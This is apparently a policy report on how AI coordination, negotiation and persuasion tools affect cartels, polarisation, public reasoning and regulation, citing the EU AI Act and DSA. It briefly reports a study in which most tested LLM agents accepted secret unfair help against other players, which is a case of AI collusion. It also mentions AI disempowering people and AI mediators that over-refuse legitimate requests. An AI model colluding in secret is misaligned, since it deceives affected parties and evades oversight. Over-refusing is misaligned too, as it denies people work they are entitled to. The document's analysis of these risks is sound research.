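Secret agreements to fix prices often collapse because the members cheat. Suppose two landlords each earn £10,000 a month when they compete and £15,000 when both keep their rents high. A landlord who secretly undercuts the other earns £20,000 a month until the other finds out, after which both go back to £10,000. Keeping the agreement for a year earns each landlord £180,000. Cheating pays better only if it stays hidden for more than six months. If confidential monitoring exposed it after one month, the cheat would earn £130,000 over the year. The landlords would then have good reason to keep their agreement, and their tenants would go on paying the higher rents.

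Anyone that people approach to join a crime or a coup might report them. In an invented example, if each of 20 recruits has a 5% chance of reporting the plan, it stays secret only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If a networking tool identified sympathisers well enough to cut that chance to 1%, the plan would stay secret 82% of the time. The fear of AI-assisted coups is based on argument alone, but there is some experimental evidence that AI agents themselves will collude. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026), most of the models tested accepted secret help against other players in a game, even when told that this was unfair.

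Background networking forces a choice between two dangers. For example, tenants who want to resist a rent rise and landlords who want to agree on one might all use the same service.

| Who can see users' requests | Tenants | Landlords |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Landlords can identify and threaten them | Tenants and regulators can catch them |
| Only the people matched | Can organise safely | Can collude safely |
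| The people matched and a regulator | Safe if the regulator is honest and secure | Risk being caught |

Open data would let an employer search for staff who want to form a union, or a government search for its critics. Private data would protect those staff and critics, but it would also hide the landlords. Giving a regulator access would be a compromise, but it would create a single store of what everybody secretly wants, which would be very useful to a corrupt official or a hacker. Forethought suggests filters that control who can see which data, but says it does not know the best solution.

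A narrower service, such as one that only finds climbing partners, would avoid some of the danger because it needs little private information from its users and is of little use to a cartel. A general service could refuse to connect competitors who want to discuss prices, though landlords, for example, could disguise that purpose.

### Stronger camps, sharper conflict

Coordination tools might also worsen polarisation. If each side of the tram dispute can quickly find its supporters, settle its internal arguments and agree on a strategy, its members have less need to deal with the other side. Moderates who once had friends in both camps may come to work with only one. A camp that suspects its rivals of organising in secret may start doing the same.

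Better organisation could have the opposite effect, because it is easier to make a deal with a united camp. If the tram's opponents have agreed among themselves to accept a different route, their negotiators can promise to drop the campaign and expect supporters to comply. If the opponents are divided, a single faction's rejection may be enough to end any compromise.

There is no direct evidence for either prediction. The negotiation experiments measured outcomes such as prices, gains and satisfaction, not hostility between political camps. The closest evidence is the experiment on X's feed algorithm, which shifted opinions but had no detectable effect on affective polarisation. Researchers could test the idea by giving some local groups a tool that finds allies only on their own side, and other groups one that also suggests deals with opponents. They could then compare how the groups feel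 about their opponents and how many agreements they reach.

### Making collusion harder

Transparency helps most when a public body is one of the parties, since residents can object to a bad contract if they can read it. It can backfire in private markets, because if every landlord has to publish rents, members of a cartel can check one another's prices without special software. Publishing only who negotiated and on what subject would avoid this, but it would expose tenants who were trying to organise.

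Auditors can test an AI mediator by posing as customers. They might ask it to help competing landlords set a common rent, wording some requests bluntly and others innocently, and count how often it refuses. They should also include legitimate requests, such as helping two charities share a van, because a mediator that refuses these is too cautious to be useful. These audits can improve commercial services, but they cannot reach people who run an open model on their own computers.

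Leniency for informers works even when outsiders cannot see the tool. Competition authorities in many countries reduce or cancel the penalty for the first member of a cartel to report it, so each member must worry that another will report first. In the landlords' example, each landlord makes £60,000 a year more from the agreement than from competing. A landlord offered immunity and a reward above that amount would do better by reporting the agreement at the start of the year, even with no fear of being caught. This seems the most promising remedy for price-fixing, because it uses the members' distrust of one another and does not require anyone to read the public's private data.

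Informers need proof, however, so the records a tool keeps matter. In Forethought's design for confidential monitoring, the auditor deletes the company's data, but both parties keep the auditor's report, which an informer could take to the authorities. A version that also deleted the report would protect a cartel from informers among its members. But keeping such records could endanger dissidents in a country where the courts serve the government. Leniency also fails if delegates arrange the collusion by themselves, because there may be no person who knows enough to report it.

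Giving everyone access to a strong delegate would address the disadvantage that Haiku's users had in Anthropic's market and help tenants organise as effectively as landlords. It would do much less to stop price-fixing, since even an excellent delegate may not help a tenant if every landlord in town has secretly agreed on the same rent.

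## Deciding who controls a tool, who gets it and when

Giving everyone a strong AI delegate would remove one unfair advantage, but someone would still have to own the delegates, and some people usually get them before others. Ownership and timing matter for every tool that people come to rely on, even those that work well.

### Harm from tools that work

Suppose the council's tram chatbot answers 10,000 questions a year, and residents trust it because it is nearly always right. The council could slant 20 answers, perhaps to people whose homes it wants to buy. Those people would believe the slanted answers because of the chatbot's record on the other 9,980. An auditor who checked 100 answers at random would have an 82% chance of finding nothing wrong (0.998¹⁰⁰), so it is better for auditors to concentrate on questions where the chatbot's owner has something to gain.

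Changing one instruction can alter every copy of a chatbot, whereas an official who wants thousands of staff to mislead the public has to persuade or threaten many of them, some of whom will reveal the plan. Forethought makes this point in *The good, the bad and the ugly* (2026), and adds that owners can distort a tool without intending to. For example, a company might use its own profits as a training signal without recognising how this biases the answers.

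When the tool's owner is a supplier to government, voters may have no way to remove that supplier. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this risk "normative centralization". Developers build their own values and limits into a model, and these become part of public administration when a government buys it. If the developer's rules stop the tram chatbot from discussing whether to cancel the contract, residents cannot vote out the developer as they could the council.

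Early users of a tool can gain a lasting advantage. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that groups with better forecasting or negotiation tools could use them to gain illegitimate advantages and, in extreme cases, to seize power. On a smaller scale, a construction firm with the only good forecasting tool might work out where a new tram line will stop and buy the land there cheaply. The former landowners would not get their land back if they were given the same tool a year later.

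An imperfect first system can also be hard to replace, because people trust what they already know. Forethought worries about this particularly because good reasoning is hard to measure. If a rival mediator summarised minority views more faithfully, few residents would notice, just as people with the weaker model in Anthropic's market did not notice they were getting worse prices.

### Why rulers might prefer a divided public

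*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) uses an economic model to examine what people in power would do if changing public opinion became cheap. In each period, a governing elite chooses between two policies. It can adopt its preferred policy only if at least half the public already supports it or if the elite pays to change enough minds. Large shifts in opinion cost disproportionately more than small ones. The elite also knows that it may prefer the other policy later if circumstances change.

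Suppose the mayor and 70% of residents support the tram, but there is a 50% chance that rising costs will make the mayor want to cancel it next year. Getting the preferred policy is worth 10 a year to the mayor, and shifting support by x percentage points costs x²/100.

If the mayor does nothing now, cancelling next year would mean cutting support from 70% to 50% at a cost of 4, so the expected cost is 2. Cutting support to 63% now costs 0.49 and lowers next year's expected cost to 0.85, for a total of 1.34. The mayor therefore does better by weakening support for the policy, even though the mayor currently wants it.

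A divided public is useful to the elite as insurance, because a small push in either direction can change the majority. Kunievsky proves that a single elite does best by leaving opinion alone or moving it closer to 50–50, and by keeping it there once it reaches that point. Cheaper persuasion speeds up the move towards an even split. If shifting opinion in the example cost ten times as much, cancelling the tram next year would cost 40 to gain 10, and the mayor would leave opinion alone.

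A rival changes the calculation. Kunievsky also studies two elites that take turns in power and always want opposite policies. An evenly split public is then easy for the next government to win over, so the current one may prefer to build a majority too large for its rival to reverse at a worthwhile cost. With the same gain of 10, the majority needed depends on the price of persuasion:

| Cost of shifting support by x points | Support that would deter a rival |
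|---|---|
| x²/10 | About 60% |
| x²/100 | About 82% |
| x²/300 | None, since even unanimous support costs only 8.3 to reverse |

Cheaper persuasion could therefore give rulers a reason to build broader agreement, until persuasion becomes so cheap that no majority is safe. In Kunievsky's long-run calculations, a cohesive society could last when persuasion was expensive, but both elites moved towards an even split when it was very cheap.

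Kunievsky models AI mainly as a fall in the cost of persuasion and does not test the model's predictions on data. Several assumptions are doubtful. Opinion in the model stays where the last government left it, but most of the AI persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in 2026 faded within months. A mayor who had to keep paying to maintain a divided public would get less from this insurance. The model also lets only the governing side change opinion, whereas real governments face opponents and journalists.

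Kunievsky's definition of polarisation is narrow too. A town split 50–50 over the tram counts as maximally polarised even if nobody cares much about it, and the model leaves out the distance between people's views and affective polarisation. The model's most useful lesson may be that the incentive doesn't require bad motives. It also applies to a mayor who wants the best policy for the town and expects to need public support to change course. One sign of the strategy would be a government secretly weakening support for its own current policy, which it would have no reason to do if it were using ordinary propaganda.

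### Loops that could make things better or worse

Forethought thinks AI could damage public reasoning through deliberate persuasion, but much of the damage could be unintended. AI may speed up technological change so much that even good tools cannot keep people informed, and it may fill the web with plausible errors and fake evidence. People frightened by the changes may think less clearly, and those who hand their thinking to AI may lose the ability to do it themselves. Some may end up in closed bubbles where AI filters everything they read.

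People could also cause the damage on purpose. Besides producing propaganda, they could use AI to discredit the institutions that check facts, bury important information under technical reports, or monitor private messages and punish dissent.

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) groups the dangers into three mechanisms. AI can persuade and manipulate people, whether or not its operator intends this. It encourages "cognitive offloading", in which people leave mental work to a machine, and this could weaken their abilities. Feedback loops between people and AI, or between AI systems, can narrow the range of ideas they draw on. Yang and colleagues say these loops already make ideas more alike and may later split people into separate groups. They expect the three mechanisms to strengthen one another.

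Forethought thinks such loops could make a society's reasoning much better or much worse. Finnveden had already argued that people who reason badly struggle to choose better tools, and Forethought adds that good reasoning also reinforces itself. Its historical examples are the Scientific Revolution for improvement and cults that cut members off from their families for decline. AI adds two more loops, because models learn from text that earlier models wrote, and early chatbots shape what users expect and will pay for.

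The evidence for the links in these loops is uneven:

| Link | Evidence | What could weaken the link |
|---|---|---|
| AI changes what people believe | Strong in experiments, though effects on policy views mostly fade | Competing sources that people can check |
| Relying on AI weakens people's thinking | A correlation that does not establish cause | Regular practice without AI |
| People with poor information choose poor tools | Indirect, since users often fail to spot errors | Independent tests with published results |
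| Users' preferences shape later models | Training experiments with small models and simulated users | Feedback from a representative group |
| Slanted AI text makes later models more slanted | Plausible, but Forethought gives no measurements | Filtering and tracing training data |

Research by Gerlich, discussed in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), found that frequent users of AI tools did worse on critical thinking, and that offloading thinking to the tools statistically accounted for part of the relationship. But people who already found critical thinking difficult may have turned to AI more often. To test whether AI use weakens critical thinking, researchers would have to assign people to different levels of use and test them without AI months later.

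Even a real feedback loop can level off. Suppose each new model adds 2 points of slant of its own and inherits a share r of its predecessor's slant. If r is below 1, the total settles at 2/(1 − r), which is 4 points when r is 0.5 and 20 when r is 0.9. It grows without limit only if r is 1 or more. The more extreme outcomes Forethought describes depend on how strong the loops are. Forethought argues that they are strong but doesn't estimate how strong.

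A loop can also narrow how people think without moving them left or right, so a check for political bias would not detect it. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns of "monocultures", in which AI agents favour the same ways of gathering information, framing problems and judging evidence. If every agent treats the tram as a question of cost per passenger, residents may stop asking what it would do to the street.

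According to Forethought, such loops stayed limited in the past because distorting public knowledge took many willing helpers and people eventually adapted to each new form of deception. AI could replace the helpers and change conditions faster than people can adapt. Forethought suspects that this favours decline, since institutions may respond too slowly to closed bubbles. But good tools may have an advantage if, for instance, faking the source of a claim is harder than tracing it.

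Facts also limit how far people can be misled. If the council says that the tram will open in May, residents will find out in May whether that was true. Facts are much less reliable at correcting beliefs about values and distant consequences, and a person inside a closed bubble may not hear about them. Rulers who distort public information might be misled by it too, because their own AI learns from the same text. However, Forethought thinks they might keep accurate sources for themselves.

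A comment under Forethought's article points out that convincing fakes can do harm without fooling anyone, if people correctly conclude that they cannot tell what is true and fall back on loyalty to their own group. Better information alone would not solve this problem. A tool that teaches residents to doubt everything could cause the same retreat into group loyalty, so tests should also check whether users still look things up.

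*A sketch of AI-driven epistemic lock-in* describes a speculative scenario in which unchecked loops could lead people to defer more and more to the AI systems they trust, and finally to hand over their resources for the systems to trade on their behalf. Each step towards this might look like a sensible use of a helpful product.

### The case for building anyway

If early tools have lasting effects, it may be better for careful people to build them than to wait. 80,000 Hours and Forethought support this work, though 80,000 Hours is more cautious and suggests that a few hundred people should do it for now. Their case depends on four claims: companies will build such tools anyway, careful early work changes which versions spread, some versions are safe enough, and those versions help people defend themselves against abuse.

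Companies may well build these tools anyway, because businesses will pay for forecasts and better negotiators, and AI companies are already improving the reasoning the tools need. But in that case, a careful developer may add very little. 80,000 Hours replies that developers can build useful tools sooner, or build ones with no obvious market, such as tools for reasoning about ethics. This reply weakens the claim that the tools are inevitable, because a tool that nobody else would build is not inevitable, and whoever builds it is responsible for the new risks as well as the new benefits.

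The claim about careful early work relies on the same forces that make a bad first system hard to replace. A good first system could set users' expectations and attract investment. Delays between invention and use also give people a chance to influence a technology. 80,000 Hours cites mRNA vaccines as an example. Researchers had proven the underlying technology by the mid-2000s, but the vaccines reached the public only in late 2020.

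The way models learn is a serious obstacle, as Barnes's early warning about training suggested. Developers can quickly find out whether a proof is correct, a program runs or a reply has changed someone's mind, and they can train a model on huge numbers of such results. Hackenburg and colleagues have already used this kind of feedback to make chatbots more persuasive. But developers may have to wait decades to learn whether advice on a 30-year tram contract was wise. Ordinary progress could therefore improve persuasion much faster than long-term judgement, and a careful team's tool would then have to compete with increasingly persuasive rivals.

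The obstacle is smaller for fact-checking, which can improve through the same kind of training because developers can check quickly whether a citation supports a claim. Developers could also test a model's judgement on past decisions, for example by giving it only the information available in 2005 and comparing its advice on contracts signed that year with what happened later. However, there are few well-documented cases to learn from, the model's training data may already include their outcomes, and the future may not resemble them.

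80,000 Hours considers fact-checkers much less dangerous than tools for persuasion or strategic planning. It admits that forecasting research might make AI better at planning, which could help AI systems disempower people, but it expects any one project to add little to the billions already going into AI. But a tool's safety can depend on one setting. Piccardi and colleagues used the same classifier to reduce hostile posts and to add more. A campaign could use a fact-checker to find out which misleading claims it fails to flag. Developers therefore have to judge a design by what it could do if a hostile owner changed it.

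The claim about defence depends partly on who wants to misuse the tools. 80,000 Hours thinks that truly malicious people are uncommon and that most harmful decisions result from misunderstanding or failures to cooperate. If so, helping everybody understand and coordinate usually does good. But a few malicious people can do great damage if they run a government or a platform, and in Kunievsky's model even well-meaning rulers have a reason to divide the public. Defensive tools also help only the people who use them, and propagandists can still reach people who don't.

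The case is therefore strongest for narrow tools whose mistakes outsiders can find, such as software that links each claim about the tram to the relevant page of the budget. It is much weaker for a general adviser whose advice residents cannot check, even if its developer is just as careful.

### Choosing how to release a tool

A developer who builds a tool must also decide who may use it. 80,000 Hours favours wide access because powerful groups will otherwise have the best technology to themselves. That argument is stronger for a tool that checks claims, since one person's use of it takes nothing from another, than for a persuasive chatbot. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* is about systems that are both extremely capable and widely available, so wider access could make the problem worse.

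Letting everyone use a tool is also different from letting everyone download the model behind it. Downloading the model frees users from the developer's control and lets researchers examine it closely, but anyone can then remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. If the model stays on the developer's computers, the developer can fix faults and block abusers, but also remains in control. A sensible compromise for many civic tools is to let everyone use them and give independent researchers deeper access.

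Publishing a tool's instructions makes hidden biases easier to find. Tsirtsis and colleagues could trace Grok's bias on abortion to one guideline because X had published the chatbot's instructions. Public code and ratings from Community Notes also allowed outsiders to look for weaknesses and test repairs. Attackers can study the same material, and ratings may reveal a person's politics even without a name. An operator can reduce these risks by releasing the ratings later and only to approved researchers, while still publishing the instructions at once. It should also record every change, because published instructions are of little use if the live tool follows different ones.

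Independent audits can cover what a tool's owner cannot publish, such as private conversations. The auditor needs the right to choose the questions, test without warning and publish the results. If the owner can replace an auditor who finds problems, the auditor has a reason to overlook them. To avoid this, a regulator could choose the auditor and the owner could pay a fixed fee.

Testing a tool in stages limits how many people it can harm if it is faulty, but small trials miss small biases. Suppose support for the tram has a standard deviation of 25 points. With 200 users and 200 non-users, the margin of error on the difference in their average support is about 5 points, so the council would probably miss a 3-point bias. With 2,000 in each group, the margin falls to about 1.5 points. The council could use the small trial to look for serious failures and the larger one to measure bias before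 opening the tool to everyone.

The council should write its stopping rule before the trial, when nobody yet has a success to defend. For example, it might pause the tool if support for the tram shifts 3 points more among users than among non-users, until an independent reviewer has checked whether better knowledge explains the difference. The rule should also specify who can stop the trial and what residents will use instead. Keeping the old comment form open makes stopping practical, and a two-year contract makes it easier to replace an imperfect first system. Even a good trial would miss effects that take years, such as a loss of skill, or that appear only once the whole town uses the tool.

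Public and private owners both have reasons to interfere with the tool. If the council owns it, residents can vote the council out and may be able to demand its records, but the mayor's campaign would benefit from controlling the town's main source of information about the tram. A private company has less interest in the mayor's re-election but more in its own revenue, and the construction firm may be one of its customers. A separate public body with its own budget, like those that run elections in some countries, could own the tool or at least control its instructions.

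Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend that governments keep records of decisions and buy AI from several suppliers. Having several suppliers makes it easier to leave one that fails or abuses its position, but gives less protection against slants that their models share, like those Tsirtsis and colleagues found across model families.

### What European law covers

Owners do not have complete freedom over these choices in the European Union, where two laws matter most. The AI Act regulates AI systems and the models behind them, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines. The DSA already applies. The AI Act applies in stages, some of which lawmakers postponed in 2026. These are the main dates from the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026:

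| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, including the one on harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, along with enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | Added bans, and transparency rules for some older systems that generate content |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as systems meant to influence elections |
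| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that a tool which subtly slants people's posts is probably legal because neither of the two laws covers it. They describe the AI Act as "not yet in force", which is out of date, but their main argument does not depend on this.

The European Commission's *AI Act* bans "harmful AI-based manipulation and deception". The ban applies only if significant harm has occurred or is likely, so a shift of a few points in a post's wording would probably not qualify. The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document their testing, but it is unclear whether they must test for slanted editing. Developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that a slanted rewrite counts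 as one, because the law's examples concern things like illegal, false or discriminatory content.

The election rules cover only systems "intended to be used" to influence a vote. A button that improves posts has no such stated purpose, even if it changes how people vote. The duty to disclose AI-written text applies only when someone publishes the text to inform people about matters of public interest, and not if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Even a required label shows only that AI was involved, not which side the AI favoured.

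The DSA looks more promising. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. These risks include harm to civic discourse and elections. But Tsirtsis and colleagues think judges might not count biased editing as a systemic risk without proof that it causes this kind of harm. Researchers may need the platforms' data to provide that proof, and platforms have been slow to cooperate. According to a report cited by Tsirtsis and colleagues, every platform has withdrawn from a voluntary commitment to support an independent body that would have helped researchers get access.

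Some recent decisions suggest that the gap could narrow. On 31 August 2026, the Commission placed ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest rules as a very large search engine. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had until the end of November to comply. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the duties apply to its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is less clear what the designation means for a conversation in which ChatGPT edits a post or discusses politics without searching the web.

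The European Commission has also objected to how a feed works, not only to the posts in it. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, from November 2026, concerns the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommendations. The finding is preliminary, but it shows that the Commission is willing to treat a ranking system's cumulative effect as a legal matter. It might treat a slant that builds up over thousands of edited posts the same way if researchers could show that the slant harmed public debate.

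Enforcement has had mixed results. The EU fined X €120 million in late 2025 for breaking the Digital Services Act, and Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that it accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, treats the investigation into sexualised images of children made with Grok as the real test. If regulators cannot act effectively against such clearly harmful material, they are unlikely to do better against a subtle political slant, where people disagree about what counts as neutral.

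A city's own tram chatbot would have far too few users to fall under the DSA's strictest rules, so the council would have to put its own protections into the contract. These could include tests with mirrored inputs, a public record of changes to the instructions, and the right to switch the tool off.
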